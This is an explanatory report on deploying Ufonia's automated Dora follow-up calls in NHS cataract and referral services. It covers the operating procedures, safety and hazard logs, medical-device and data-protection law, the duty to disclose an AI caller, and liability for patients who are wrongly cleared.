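Royal Devon & Exeter NHS Foundation Trust's *DORA Ufonia Telemedicine Service* (2023) describes how staff would transfer data by hand in the trust's 2023 pilot. They would collect the patients' details in the Epic record system, export them as a CSV file (a plain table that opens in any spreadsheet) and send the file to Ufonia by secure email. Ufonia would return the answers the same way, as a second CSV file and a PDF for each patient, and the PDFs would go into the patients' records.

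Each of these handovers can fail without anyone noticing. The email may sit in the inbox of someone on leave, or two people may send the same file, so every patient gets two calls. A PDF filed in the wrong record leaves one patient without a result and gives another patient a result that isn't theirs.

The British trial used manual entry, which was simpler. An operator typed in each patient's details to start the call and wrote a summary in the record afterwards, according to the ISRCTN registry. That is manageable for about 200 patients, but the integrated care board (ICB) expected 15,000 a year. If typing took two minutes per patient, it alone would take 500 hours a year.

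A direct connection to the record system would remove most of this work. Royal Devon University Healthcare was considering one in 2023, and its *Ufonia (IA1422) update* (2025) still calls it a long-term plan. In California, software that prepares patients for colonoscopies and other gut examinations already uses data from Epic to tailor its instructions, according to UC San Diego Health's *First of its kind AI voice tool redefines GI procedure prep*. But a direct connection can break, and staff who no longer handle the files are less likely to notice.

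With either method, the coordinator should send the number of patients along with the list, and before the first call the supplier should confirm how many it loaded. If the coordinator sent 46 and the supplier loaded 45, they can find the missing patient that morning.

### Warning the patient

Patients are more likely to answer a call they expect. Ufonia's director of operations gave this as one reason for the high pick-up rate at Frimley Health, which had the best completion rates in its regional group. She has an interest in the result, but her explanation is plausible.

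According to NHS Hampshire and Isle of Wight's *You’ve just been referred for cataract surgery by your Optometrist or GP*, patients get a text with the date and time of the call after a referral. For a check after surgery, they get a letter when they leave hospital and a text as a reminder. The letter matters because not everyone can receive a text. Health Business' *Hospital trials AI assistant to help with follow-up appointments* reports that the texts at Milton Keynes go to patients with mobile phones, so the coordinator needs to identify patients who only have a landline and make sure they get a letter.

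A text from an unknown number can itself look like a scam, so it helps to post a notice on the hospital's website, as Leicester did. Oxford University Hospitals posted one for a pilot with gastroenterology patients who had waited a long time for a first appointment, and gave the secretaries' email address for questions. A phone number would suit more of these patients. Switchboard staff also need to know about the calls, because a receptionist who has never heard of Dora may tell a worried caller that the call was a scam.

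Some phones block the call before the patient hears it ring. Maidstone and Tunbridge Wells NHS Trust asks patients with a call blocker to save Dora's number in their contacts, and prints a QR code that adds it. The code helps people with smartphones, but many call blockers are on landlines, so the discharge nurse should also ask whether the patient has a call blocker and who could change its settings.

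### Saying that the caller is software, and checking identity

The software should tell patients that it is automated before it asks for anything, so that they can decide whether to give their date of birth to a machine. Dora should do this in its greeting, which comes before the identity check.

Imperial College London's *Autonomous telephone follow-up after cataract surgery* (2021), the information sheet for the British trial, told participants in advance that the system was a computer and that they could ask for a review if they disagreed with the plan at the end of the call. Patients in a routine service sign no consent form and may not have read the letter, so the first sentence of the call has to tell them that they are speaking to a computer. It could be as plain as "This is an automated call from the hospital, and I am a computer."

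The next sentence should offer a human caller. The Hampshire page and the Maidstone leaflet list the patients Dora can't speak to, but neither explains how someone who could use Dora can choose a person instead. A hospital that offers this choice should reserve staff time for the patients who take it.

In *AI-Enabled Postoperative Follow-up Calls*, a report from the European society of cataract surgeons (ESCRS), patients confirm their identity by giving their name and date of birth. A husband or wife can pass this check. It is probably good enough for asking whether an eye is red, but not for reading out a test result.

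Until the patient passes the identity check, the software shouldn't mention the eye clinic or the operation, because anyone may have picked up. It shouldn't mention them in a voicemail either. But a message that reveals nothing sounds like a scam, so naming the hospital but not the department seems about right.

The identity check makes patients prove who they are but gives them no proof of who is calling, and fraudsters can make a false number appear on a phone. In Hampshire and Maidstone, patients can ring Dora themselves within 48 hours of the hospital arranging the call, so a suspicious patient can hang up and dial the number printed in the hospital's letter. This is better proof than anything the software could say.

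Failed checks can also mean that the call list contains errors. If somebody sorts one column of a spreadsheet without the others, phone numbers end up beside the wrong names. Five failed checks in one morning are more likely to come from a faulty list than from five confused patients, so the coordinator should pause the calls and inspect the list.

### Filing the report and acting on it

The coordinator files each report using the patient's NHS number and date of birth, because a name alone can match two patients. Under the ICB's plan, staff match the patient's identifiers before a referral goes to the next provider. The coordinator should also mark the report as awaiting review. Otherwise, a doctor who finds the PDF in the record may assume a colleague has already dealt with it.

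A PDF report is easier to read in the patient's record than a CSV file, but staff need the CSV file to sort and count outcomes. Royal Devon's choice to receive both was sensible.

The SOP should have someone read patients' answers to reminder calls the same day. Patients at Maidstone and Tunbridge Wells can tell Dora that they can't attend, but Dora can't change the appointment, so staff have to act on the answer. Suppose a patient tells the software on Monday that she can't come for surgery on Thursday. If nobody reads the report by Wednesday, her slot goes unused, and the hospital may record her as having failed to attend although she gave three days' notice. The software should also tell her that her appointment stands until a member of staff contacts her.

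Hospitals should consider which staff will act on the reports. During its pilot, UC San Diego Health found that nurses from its outpatient clinics were better suited to the follow-up calls than nurses from the procedure unit, who had no experience of coordinating care outside that unit. An eye hospital might likewise find that its theatre nurses are less suited to this work.

### Reconciling patients and outcomes

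The coordinator has to match NHS numbers as well as compare the number of patients sent with the number of outcomes received, because the totals can agree even when a patient's report is missing. For example, if one of 40 patients has two reports and another has none, there are still 40 reports.

Patients can also disappear before the list reaches the supplier or after the report comes back. This invented week at an eye clinic has a gap at each stage:

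| Starting number | Where the patients should be | Found | Missing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60 operations | On the call list or in another form of follow-up | 46 + 12 = 58 | 2 |
| 46 patients on the call list | Cleared, flagged or incomplete | 27 + 13 + 5 = 45 | 1 |
| 18 flagged or incomplete | Closed by staff or still open | 14 + 3 = 17 | 1 |

The supplier can detect only the gap in the middle row. It doesn't know about the two patients whom nobody put on a list, perhaps because the surgeon forgot to tick a box. The coordinator can find them only by starting from the operating theatre's records.

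### Closing the case

A nurse closes a flagged case after speaking to the patient and arranging whatever the patient needs. A cleared case closes after the type of review the hospital has chosen. The software should never close an incomplete case, so the procedure has to specify what happens to patients nobody can reach.

In the Hampshire service, if a patient doesn't answer, Dora tries several times within 30 minutes, leaves a voicemail, and calls again later that day or within a few days. If a final attempt also fails, the patient goes to the nearest NHS trust. Those patients keep their referral but lose the choice of hospital that the call would have offered. The Maidstone leaflet uses much of the same wording but describes no step after the rescheduled call. The trust may well have one, but patients can't learn about it from the leaflet.

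### When the system is down

Ufonia tests its business continuity plan every year, but that plan covers only Ufonia's side, so the hospital needs its own. The ICB's form required the board to use the risk table to list any continuity risks it had identified. The table lists two risks of data errors and one of a data breach, but no risk of an outage.

The procedure should deal separately with three kinds of failure:

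- If the software can't make calls, the coordinator tells the patients and rebooks them. Hampshire's patients can expect a new time as close as possible to the original one.
- If transcription fails, the software may still dial patients but not understand them. The ICB's service used the American company Deepgram to transcribe calls, so a fault far outside the hospital could cause this. The supplier should stop the calls rather than let patients repeat themselves to a deaf machine.
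- If the hospital's record system is down, the reports have nowhere to go. The nurse needs another way to see the flagged ones, such as a secure mailbox.

In all three cases, the clinic needs a copy of the call list that it can use without the failed system. After a one-day outage, a nurse could phone 40 patients in a little under seven hours, at ten minutes each. After a week, there would be 200 patients and 33 hours of calls, which few clinics could absorb. The SOP should therefore rank the patients, with those who have had surgery ahead of those due a reminder about an appointment next month, and questionnaire calls last.

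### Reporting incidents and training staff

Staff should report an incident even after they have fixed it, because a hospital can't count problems that staff fix without reporting, as HSIB found in its study of unbooked appointments. Reportable incidents include a call to someone who has died, a report in the wrong record, a patient with no recorded outcome, and a cleared patient who turns out to have needed care.

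Whoever discovers the problem makes sure the patient is safe before doing anything else. The coordinator then asks the supplier to keep the recording, transcript and software version number before they are routinely deleted. Ufonia logs who looks at patient data and when, which can help show where a file went wrong. Finally, someone has to check whether other patients had the same problem, because a shifted column affects everyone on the list, unlike a misheard answer, which may affect only one person.

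Most of the training can be short. In *Conversational Large Language Models for Vestibular Diagnosis in Outpatient Clinics*, a study of software that questions patients with dizziness, nurses received a one-hour briefing and a written SOP. They read the software's questions aloud and typed in the patients' answers, which they were supposed to preserve except for such things as filler words. The researchers didn't formally audit whether the typed answers matched what patients said, so it's unclear how well the briefing worked.

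A hospital can improve training at little cost by testing staff on the tasks they will do. The coordinator could check a practice list that includes a patient who has died, a duplicate entry and a phone number with a missing digit. The nurse could listen to a few recordings and compare them with the reports. Receptionists mainly need to know that the calls are genuine and how to move a patient to a human caller.

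### Approving changes

Royal Devon carried out a second data-protection assessment when it extended the pilot to new kinds of call and added Google's cloud service. It had also planned a new assessment for any direct connection to Epic. These assessments are good practice, but they cover only changes in how the hospital uses data. Rewording the question about pain, for example, could change which patients are flagged without changing any data flow.

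The British trial controlled its script more strictly. Under its protocol, Imperial College London's *A clinical investigation of an autonomous phone conversational agent* (2021), the lead doctors at the two hospitals would review the script in advance. The protocol also allowed four weeks for finding and fixing problems before the main trial began. UC San Diego Health worked faster, meeting daily and making improvements during development. Both approaches suit a small pilot, where the people making the changes know about every call. But in a routine service, a nurse reading the call reports may not know that somebody changed a question the day before.

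The SOP can match the approval to the risk of the change:

| Change | Who approves it | What to test first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Calling hours or caller's number | Clinic coordinator and lead nurse | A call to a staff phone, and every letter and web page that gives the old details |
| Wording of a question | Clinical lead | Scripted calls, then full review of the first real ones |
| Transcription service, classifier or LLM | Clinical lead and clinical safety officer | Old recordings, scripted calls, then full review of the first real ones |
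| New operation or language | Both of these and the data-protection officer | A separate pilot |

Old recordings are a good test of a new transcription service or classifier. The supplier runs several hundred past calls through the new version and compares the outcomes with the old ones. A clinician then listens to every call that was previously flagged but is now cleared. Old recordings are less useful for testing a new question, because nobody knows how the patients would have answered it.

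None of this can happen unless the supplier tells the hospital about changes, including changes made by companies whose services the supplier buys. The clinical safety officer, who oversees the safety of the hospital's IT systems, also has to update the safety documents. Some hospitals may not have all of these documents. Central London Community Healthcare NHS Trust's *Clinical Safety of Health IT Systems* (2025) reports that 32 of the trust's 48 systems had safety reports from both the manufacturer and the trust, though some of the others may not have needed them.

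Leaflets need updating as well. The Hampshire page and the Maidstone leaflet both state that patients cannot call Dora back and then, in the next sentence, that they now can. Evidently, someone added the information about the new feature without deleting the old answer.

### Suspending the service

In a routine service, someone on duty must be able to stop the calls the same day a problem appears. The trial protocol set aside a section for stopping guidelines, and a steering board was to meet every two months, but a clinic making 40 calls a day would make about 1,700 calls between meetings.

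Some events justify stopping at once: a cleared patient who suffers serious harm, reports that reach the wrong records, an emergency symptom that the software ignored, or the absence of anyone to act on flags. Other faults show up only in the numbers. At Oxford and Buckinghamshire, Dora flagged 37% of completed calls. For 40 completed calls a day, the usual range, set at three standard deviations either side of the average, is

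$$40 \times 0.37 \pm 3\sqrt{40 \times 0.37 \times 0.63} = 14.8 \pm 9.2$$

A day with 5 or fewer flags, or with 24 or more, would therefore be unusual. Chance alone would produce such a day slightly less than once in 250 working days. A low count is more dangerous than a high one because staff will notice a surge in flags but may not question a quiet day. A low count could result from a software update that has begun to record "a bit sore" as no pain.

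Any nurse should be able to pause the calls for a day without asking permission. Calls should restart only when the clinical lead and the clinical safety officer know the cause of the problem and agree to restart them. During a pause, staff still have to work through the flags already raised and follow up the patients who would have had calls. If the clinic has no capacity for that, managers will be tempted to keep a faulty system running.

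### A specimen procedure

The roles and times below are examples for one eye clinic. Its doctors would have to set the real ones.

Version 1.0 of this procedure covers follow-up calls three weeks after cataract surgery. The clinical lead for cataract surgery owns it, and it is due for review every 12 months and after every serious incident. Calls run from 9 am to 3 pm, except on Fridays, when they stop at noon.

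| Step | Who | Action and time limit | If it fails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Select | Coordinator | Two working days before: compare the theatre records with the eligibility rules. Put everyone else on the clinic's own follow-up list. Check phone numbers. | Ask the patient's GP practice for the number |
| 2. Send | Coordinator | By noon the day before: send the list and the number of patients. On the morning: check for deaths. | If the supplier's count differs, hold the calls |
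| 3. Warn | Discharge nurse, supplier | At discharge: give the patient a letter with the date, time and caller's number. The day before: send a text. | No mobile: coordinator phones |
| 4. Introduce | Software | Say that the call is automated and offer a human caller. | Nurse phones the same day |
| 5. Identify | Software | Check name and date of birth before mentioning the operation. | After two attempts, end the call. Coordinator phones the next working day |
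| 6. File | Coordinator | By 4 pm (Fridays 1 pm): match NHS number and date of birth, file the report, mark it as awaiting review. | Return the report to the supplier and log an incident |
| 7. Review | Eye clinic nurse | Emergencies: at once. Other reports: the same day. Phone flagged patients, most urgent first. | On-call eye doctor takes over |
| 8. Reconcile | Coordinator | By 4:30 pm (Fridays 1:30 pm): match every patient sent with one outcome. Weekly: match operations with follow-up. | Nurse phones any patient without an outcome the next working day |
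| 9. Close | Eye clinic nurse | Close cleared cases after review, and others after speaking to the patient and arranging any care. | No contact after three days: post an appointment and keep the case open |

**Downtime.** If calls have not restarted within two hours, the coordinator tells the patients and the nurse phones those whose check can't wait.

**Incidents.** Whoever finds a problem makes the patient safe and reports it the same day. The coordinator asks the supplier to keep the recording.

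**Changes.** The supplier gives 20 working days' notice. Nothing goes live until the clinical lead signs the new version.

**Suspension.** Any nurse may stop the calls. The clinical lead and the clinical safety officer together decide when to restart them.

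## Legal duties, safety evidence and responsibility for errors

Besides a written procedure for staff, a hospital needs evidence that the calls are safe enough to make. In England, two sets of rules require that evidence. Medical device law covers the product, and two NHS safety standards together cover the product and how each hospital uses it. Data protection law also applies, but only to the handling of patients' information.

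### When call software counts as a medical device

Software is a medical device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing, monitoring or treating disease. A call that asks about symptoms and recommends whether a clinician should review the patient has such a purpose, but a reminder call does not. Waiting-list calls are harder to classify. Asking whether a patient still wants surgery is administrative, but software that also ranked patients by their worsening symptoms would serve a clinical purpose.

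The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) makes a similar distinction for software that listens to consultations. It does not regulate products intended only to transcribe, summarise, draft letters or suggest codes for a clinician to review, according to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*. Dora does more than these products because it recommends an outcome.

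British law sorts devices into classes by risk, and Dora is in class I, the lowest. Kaas and colleagues place it there under rule 12 of an older European directive, the default for powered devices and software that no other rule covers. Sevgi and colleagues report that it was still in class I in July 2026.

The maker of a class I device must keep a technical file, evaluate the clinical evidence, monitor the product after sale and report serious incidents. British monitoring duties became stricter in June 2025, according to the consultancy RegDesk. But for software like Dora, no outside body has to examine the evidence before patients get calls. The maker itself declares that the product complies, applies the UKCA mark (the British conformity mark) and registers it with the MHRA.

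Buckinghamshire, Oxfordshire and Berkshire West ICB was wrong to write that the MHRA had "awarded" Dora's mark. A hospital that thinks the regulator has tested the software may ask fewer questions of its own. Ufonia has published more evidence than many suppliers, but a hospital can't judge the quality of that evidence from Dora's class I status.

The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, an independent body that advised the government, found that manufacturers themselves classify many AI products as class I, which limits understanding of the risks and benefits to patients. The trade body ABHI calls enforcement of these rules "especially low-visibility". Its criticism has some credibility because its members would bear much of the cost of stricter enforcement.

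### What reform would change

In May 2026 the MHRA published draft regulations with new classification rules. Software would generally stay in class I, according to Latham & Watkins' *MHRA Publishes Draft Amendment to the UK Medical Devices Regulations* (2026). The law firm expected the regulations to be adopted in December 2026 and take effect in June 2027, so the existing rules still govern Dora in December 2026.

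The draft would also ban misleading or unsupported claims about a device's safety or performance in sales material. For example, a maker would need evidence to advertise that its software "manages" 70% of cases.

A larger reform is at an earlier stage. On 6 October 2026, the government accepted all 44 of the National Commission's recommendations, according to MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations on the Regulation of AI* (2026). Accepting them did not immediately change the law. The MHRA plans to consult by spring 2027 on which software counts as a device and how to classify it, according to Burges Salmon's *UK Regulation Of AI In Healthcare Will Move To Lifecycle Monitoring* (2026).

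Under one proposal, makers of software that changes after sale would describe future changes in a "predetermined change control plan". If an approved body (an organisation that certifies devices) accepted the plan, the maker could make those changes without full recertification. This would add little protection for class I software, which doesn't need an approved body's certification. If a new version of Dora still fits class I, Ufonia can replace rule-based dialogue with an LLM based on its own assessment. The classification consultation therefore matters more for these calls than the rules on change plans.

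### The European Union and the United States

In the EU, software making the same symptom call would normally need an outside check. Rule 11 of the EU's Medical Device Regulation puts software in at least class IIa if it provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment. The class is higher if a wrong decision could cause serious or irreversible harm, as missing a retinal tear can. For class IIa and above, a notified body (the EU's version of an approved body) reviews the maker's evidence before sale.

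The British draft appears to have no separate software rule like the EU's Rule 11, according to LexBlog's *Draft UK Medical Device Amending Regulations* (2026). This difference could shrink, because in December 2025 the European Commission proposed moving some software down to class I.

AI devices that need a notified body's review also count as high-risk under the EU's AI Act, which adds duties such as risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

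In the United States, administrative software falls outside device law, and so does some software that advises health professionals. Advisory software qualifies only if professionals can review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't have to rely mainly on it. A report that quotes the patient's answers might meet that condition, but a report containing only the word "cleared" would not. Reassurance given directly to a patient wouldn't qualify either, because the patient isn't a health professional. Software outside these exemptions generally needs Food and Drug Administration review before sale, unless the agency has exempted that type of product from review.

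### England's paired safety standards

Device law does not settle whether a particular hospital can use a product safely. England's two standards for health IT address this by giving the maker and the hospital parallel duties. Kaas and colleagues report that both standards apply to most uses of Dora.

| | DCB0129 | DCB0160 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who must comply | The maker | The hospital or other organisation that uses the system |
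| What they must establish | The product is acceptably safe for its intended use | The product is acceptably safe in this clinic, with these staff and patients |
| Who leads the work | The maker's clinical safety officer | The hospital's clinical safety officer |
| Example of a hazard | The classifier misreads an answer about floaters | A flagged report arrives when nobody is on duty |

The maker and the hospital each keep a hazard log, which lists the ways the system could harm patients, with a risk rating and a control for each. They also each write a clinical safety case, a documented argument, with evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The hospital draws on the maker's documents but has to add the hazards that its own staffing, patients and computer systems create.

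Neither standard requires an outside examiner to approve the safety case. The protection comes from the maker and the hospital examining the same system from different positions, and much of it is lost if the hospital simply copies the maker's log.

Ufonia has also carried out a failure modes and effects analysis, according to Kaas and colleagues. This is a part-by-part review of how a system could fail and what would happen after each failure. It suits a chain of steps like Dora's.

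### A worked hazard-log entry

The entry below is an invented example for an eye clinic, based on the Dutch floaters case. The ratings use a matrix from NHS guidance that combines severity and likelihood into a score from 1 (acceptable) to 5 (unacceptable).

| Field | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Hazard | The software records an important symptom as absent and clears the patient |
| Cause | The software fails to capture "yes, some new ones", repeats the question, and lets a later "no" replace the missing answer |
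| Effect | Nobody examines a torn retina before it detaches |
| Possible harm | Permanent loss of sight in one eye |
| Initial risk | Severity major, likelihood low: 3 |
| Maker's control | Label the symptom inconclusive when a "no" follows an answer the software couldn't interpret |
| Hospital's controls | Listen to calls with repeated symptom questions before discharge; give every patient a list of warning symptoms and an emergency number |
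| Evidence needed | Replayed recordings show that the new rule flags these calls; staff records show that someone listened |
| Remaining risk | Severity major, likelihood very low: 2 |
| Owners | The two clinical safety officers |

The controls deliberately leave out clinician review of the report, because the report would show no floaters. A hospital that listed this review as the main control would lower the risk rating without reducing the risk. A random audit of recordings happens after discharge, so the log should list it only as a way to detect the fault.

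Likelihood is the hardest field to fill in. Suppose that one patient in 1,000 has a retinal tear that causes new floaters at the time of the call. In the British trial, Dora missed new floaters in 3 of 23 patients, or 13%. Suppose also that Dora flags half of the missed patients for another reason, and that half of the rest seek help in time anyway. The expected number of patients left without timely care in 10,000 calls is then

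$$10{,}000 \times 0.001 \times 0.13 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 \approx 0.33$$

That is about one patient in 30,000 calls. This estimate is very rough because three of the inputs are guesses and the 95% confidence interval for the 13% runs from about 5% to 32%.

Even so, the calculation shows why the hospital and the supplier may rate the same hazard differently in their logs. A hospital making 2,000 of these calls a year would expect one such patient in 15 years, while a supplier making 60,000 a year across many hospitals would expect two every year. The hospital therefore can't judge the risk from its own incident record, and its contract should require the supplier to report relevant cases from other hospitals.

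### The ethics assurance case for Dora

A safety case can show that a system is acceptably safe without showing that its use is fair. Kaas and colleagues tried to build a broader argument that using Dora is ethically acceptable, meaning that nobody it affects could reasonably object. They worked through the supporting premises in four workshops and describe the results as interim.

| Premise | Support | Evidence or judgement |
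| --- | --- | --- |
| Patients benefit | In a survey, 56% gave Dora 9 or 10 out of 10 | Evidence on convenience, mostly judgement on health |
| Hospitals benefit | An estimated saving of about £2,550, from comparing 92 Dora follow-ups with 97 standard ones | Evidence from a small comparison |
| Clinicians benefit | They could spend less time on routine calls | Judgement, because it depends on how managers use the time |
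| Risks to patients are under control | The accuracy trial, the failure analysis and the NHS standards | Evidence, plus a judgement that the remaining risk is tolerable |
| Risks to clinicians are under control | Discussion of workload, skills and legal exposure | Judgement, with considerable uncertainty |
| Dora doesn't unduly restrict patients or clinicians | Discussion of consent, influence and the power to intervene | Judgement, left partly open |
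| Benefits, risks and restrictions fall fairly | Discussion that builds on all the other premises | Judgement |

The evidence is strongest on convenience and cost. The case for health benefits is weaker because it relies partly on the idea that consistent calls lead to better outcomes, which no Dora study has tested against usual care. Kaas and colleagues recognise that removing the easy calls could make clinicians' work worse. Trainees would lose practice, and experienced staff might see only difficult cases and burn out sooner.

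The premise about restrictions is that Dora should not deceive people or push them into behaviour they wouldn't endorse. It should also base its recommendations on relevant facts, have people's informed consent and allow them to intervene. The team was satisfied that Dora does not deceive people and that it uses relevant facts. It found consent limited, because patients consent only by accepting and continuing the call, and individual clinicians usually have no say in whether their hospital uses Dora. Patients can hang up, but clinicians can do little once the software has the call list, especially if it phones 80 patients at the same time.

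To test fairness, the team asked whether anyone bears only risk, whether anyone takes on risk for a minimal benefit without compensation, and whether anyone directly at risk faces undue restrictions. They found no clear problem, provided that the restrictions on patients and clinicians aren't "undue". But they left open whether those restrictions are undue, so the fairness premise is not yet established.

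The workshops also lacked patient representatives and frontline clinicians, who were among the people best placed to object. The authors, half of them Ufonia employees, ran the workshops themselves and had to imagine those objections, which is useful but a poor substitute for asking. They planned to include both groups later.

The exercise produced practical proposals, including letting patients choose a human caller, giving worried patients a number to ring, and setting clearer rules on responsibility. It also drew attention to the position of frontline clinicians, which a safety analysis might have missed. It seems valuable for finding problems, but it doesn't fully establish that Dora's use is acceptable, and Kaas and colleagues don't claim that it does.

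### Who controls the data, and where it goes

Under data protection law, the controller decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. In ordinary deployments of Dora, the hospital is the controller and Ufonia is the processor, but in the Buckinghamshire, Oxfordshire and Berkshire West referral service, the integrated care board (ICB) is the controller. A processor that used recordings for its own purposes, such as developing another product, would normally become a controller for that use.

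The ICB based its use of patients' data on its public duties and the provision of health care, not on consent. For confidentiality, it relied on patients' reasonable expectation that the NHS would share their details after a referral. Relying on that expectation is sensible for the referral letter, but few patients would expect their voice data to be sent to another continent.

Amazon and Google store the service's data within the European Economic Area, but Deepgram transcribes the live audio at data centres in the western and midwestern United States. The audio is encrypted in transit, but Deepgram's software has to decrypt it to transcribe it. According to the ICB, Deepgram keeps no patient data and does not use the calls to train its models. The paperwork includes a data processing agreement, a transfer risk assessment and standard contractual clauses with a UK addendum.

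These are the usual safeguards, and live transcription without storage carries less risk than an archive of recordings abroad. But a hospital that asks only where the data is stored could truthfully be told "in Europe" and not learn that data is also processed in the United States.

### When a clearance becomes an automated decision

Data protection law also affects the choice between full and flag-only review. Since February 2026, amended British rules have given organisations more freedom to automate decisions but have kept tight limits on decisions that use health data. If such a decision has a significant effect on someone and involves no meaningful human input, the organisation generally needs the person's explicit consent. The main alternative is a substantial public interest together with either a contract or legal authority.

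If clinicians read each report and can change the outcome, they make the decision. If they read only flagged reports, the software arguably decides who gets further care. The ICB's chosen basis, the provision of health care, would not be enough on its own to allow the software to make that decision. Approving 200 clearances with one click may not count as meaningful human input either.

One question on the ICB's form was how the project would affect people's rights, including their rights over automated decisions. The ICB answered only that it would remain responsible for handling information requests. That answer may be enough for a referral service in which providers do their own triage, but a hospital that plans to have clinicians review only flagged calls would need a fuller one.

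### Why a data-protection assessment cannot replace a safety case

The ICB's risk table covers data errors and a data breach but has no entry for a missed symptom, although Dora asks referred patients about their symptoms.

Adding a line to the table wouldn't solve the problem, because the controls don't check whether answers are correct. The ICB planned to check that referrals were complete, match patients' identifiers and make certain fields compulsory. A record that incorrectly reads "New floaters: no" can pass all three checks.

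The two documents also differ in how they measure harm. The ICB rated the possible harm from data errors as minimal and from a breach as significant. A clinical safety officer might reverse that order, since a misheard symptom can lead to the loss of sight in an eye, which is usually worse than the harm from a leaked appointment date.

Royal Devon & Exeter NHS Foundation Trust published an even shorter summary for its pre-operative calls. The only clinical change it mentions is that the calls should reduce the need for nurses to assess patients before surgery. The rest describes how files move between the hospital and Ufonia. Hospitals often don't publish their safety cases, so neither document proves that the organisation lacked one. Anyone who wants to know how a hospital controls the risk of missed symptoms should ask for its DCB0160 safety case and hazard log.

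### Duties to disclose an AI caller

Britain has no general law requiring a caller to reveal that it is software. Data protection law requires openness about the use of personal data, and the rules on automated marketing calls don't cover clinical follow-up. The National Commission's recommendations could lead to a right for patients to know when their care involves AI, according to Eastern Eye's *Can rules built for stethoscopes and plasters keep up*.

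The EU already has such a duty. Since August 2026, providers of AI systems that interact directly with people have had to design them so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The delay to the high-risk duties doesn't affect this duty.

Since January 2025, California has required hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices to tell patients when a message about their clinical information was produced by generative AI, and to explain how to reach a human. In audio messages, the notice must come at both the start and the end. The rule doesn't apply to administrative messages, such as appointment bookings, or to messages that a licensed professional has read and reviewed.

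Calls in which an LLM discusses eye symptoms with a Californian patient would need both notices, because no professional can review each sentence before the patient hears it. It is less certain whether calls with rule-based dialogue need them. People wrote the words, but a synthetic voice speaks them, and California's definition of generative AI includes systems that generate audio. A hospital could avoid this uncertainty by giving the notices anyway.

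The federal Telephone Consumer Protection Act, which aims to limit nuisance calls, restricts calls that use an artificial voice. In 2024 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) confirmed that this includes AI-generated voices. Such calls to mobile phones generally need the patient's prior consent, but patients who give a hospital their number usually consent to calls about their care by doing so. The call must identify the organisation responsible at the start, but this rule does not require it to disclose that the caller is software.

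An exemption allows some health calls to mobiles without consent, but at most once a day and generally for no more than a minute. A seven-minute symptom check wouldn't qualify, and neither would Leicester's three attempts ten minutes apart. An American hospital should record consent instead of relying on the exemption. It should also take legal advice, because a 2025 Supreme Court decision lets lower courts disagree with the FCC's reading of the Act.

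Telling patients that a call uses AI could make some calls less informative. Eastern Eye cites a University of Edinburgh study in which patients were less willing to reveal sensitive matters, such as a history of substance abuse, if they knew that AI would process the consultation. This probably matters little for a question about floaters, but it could matter before an anaesthetic. Having a nurse ask the sensitive questions is better than hiding the software, which would get franker answers by misleading patients.

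### Who answers for a wrongly cleared patient

Suppose the software misses a woman's new floaters, a clinician reads the reassuring summary and discharges her, and her retina then detaches. She can't sue the software, because AI has no legal personality in England and Wales. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, chaired by one of England's most senior judges, has confirmed this, according to Mondaq's *AI In Healthcare*. The possible defendants are the hospital, the supplier and the clinician.

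The hospital is the most obvious party to hold responsible for an error, because it owes its patients reasonable care and is liable for negligence by its employees. In *Darnley v Croydon Health Services NHS Trust* (2018), a receptionist told a man with a head injury that he would wait up to four or five hours, although a nurse would have seen him within about 30 minutes. He left, and later suffered permanent brain damage. The Supreme Court held the trust responsible for the misleading information, even though the receptionist had no clinical role.

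A court could extend that reasoning to an automated voice that tells a patient there are no concerns. But software can't be careless in the way a receptionist can, so the patient would probably have to show that hospital staff failed to take reasonable care in choosing, testing or monitoring it. The hazard log would then be evidence. A hospital that had identified the floaters problem and done nothing would have a weak defence, and one that had never looked for such problems might not have a much stronger one.

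The supplier may be liable for negligence if it knew of a fault and didn't fix it, or if its own reviewer wrongly changed an outcome. British law also makes producers liable for defective products without proof of negligence, but it isn't settled whether that covers software supplied as an online service. A new EU directive settles the point by treating software as a product, and applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026.

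English courts judge a clinician's conduct by whether a responsible body of professionals would have acted the same way and whether that practice withstands logical scrutiny. The General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, holds doctors responsible for the decisions they make when using AI. A doctor therefore has no complete defence in saying that the software cleared the patient, but these rules don't establish how much a doctor must do to check a summary that looks normal.

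The answer depends on where the error arose:

| What went wrong | Who most likely answers |
| --- | --- |
| The supplier knew that the software lost some answers and didn't fix it | The supplier, and the hospital if it knew or should have known |
| The supplier's reviewer changed "flagged" to "cleared" | The supplier, and possibly the hospital |
| The hospital stopped reviewing cleared calls without evidence that this was safe | The hospital |
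| The report mentioned new floaters and the clinician overlooked them | The hospital pays for its employee's negligence, and the clinician may face professional questions |
| The patient had no symptoms to report | Perhaps nobody, unless replacing the examination with a call was itself unreasonable |

The patient must also prove that the mistake caused her loss. She can do so if prompt laser treatment would probably have saved her sight, but her claim would probably fail if she had an infection and early treatment would have given her only a 40% chance of keeping it. In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), a delayed cancer diagnosis cut a man's chance of survival from 42% to 25%, and he lost his claim because he would probably not have survived even with a prompt diagnosis.

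These cases apply general principles to older facts, so it is uncertain how far they apply here. The National Commission's call for evidence drew 761 responses. In each group of respondents, between 77% and 88% said the liability framework was insufficient or had significant gaps. People who answer calls for evidence tend to be dissatisfied already, but the agreement across patients, clinicians and industry is notable.

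### The reviewer who takes the blame

Kaas and colleagues warn that the frontline clinician could become a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame for a system's failure despite having little control over it. A nurse who has two minutes per report, no recording of the call and no say in whether the hospital uses the software fits that description.

English law partly answers the objection. The NHS hospital, not the nurse, normally pays the compensation, and a court is unlikely to find her negligent for missing something that no reasonable reader could have found in the summary. But an internal investigation or a complaint to her regulator can harm her long before a court considers the case. Her name is on the discharge, and the record may not show who decided to give her only the summary.

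Reviewers should sometimes be responsible for errors. If a report states that a patient has new floaters and flashing lights, a reviewer who overlooks them has made an ordinary clinical error. The objection applies when the hospital asks reviewers to vouch for facts they can't check.

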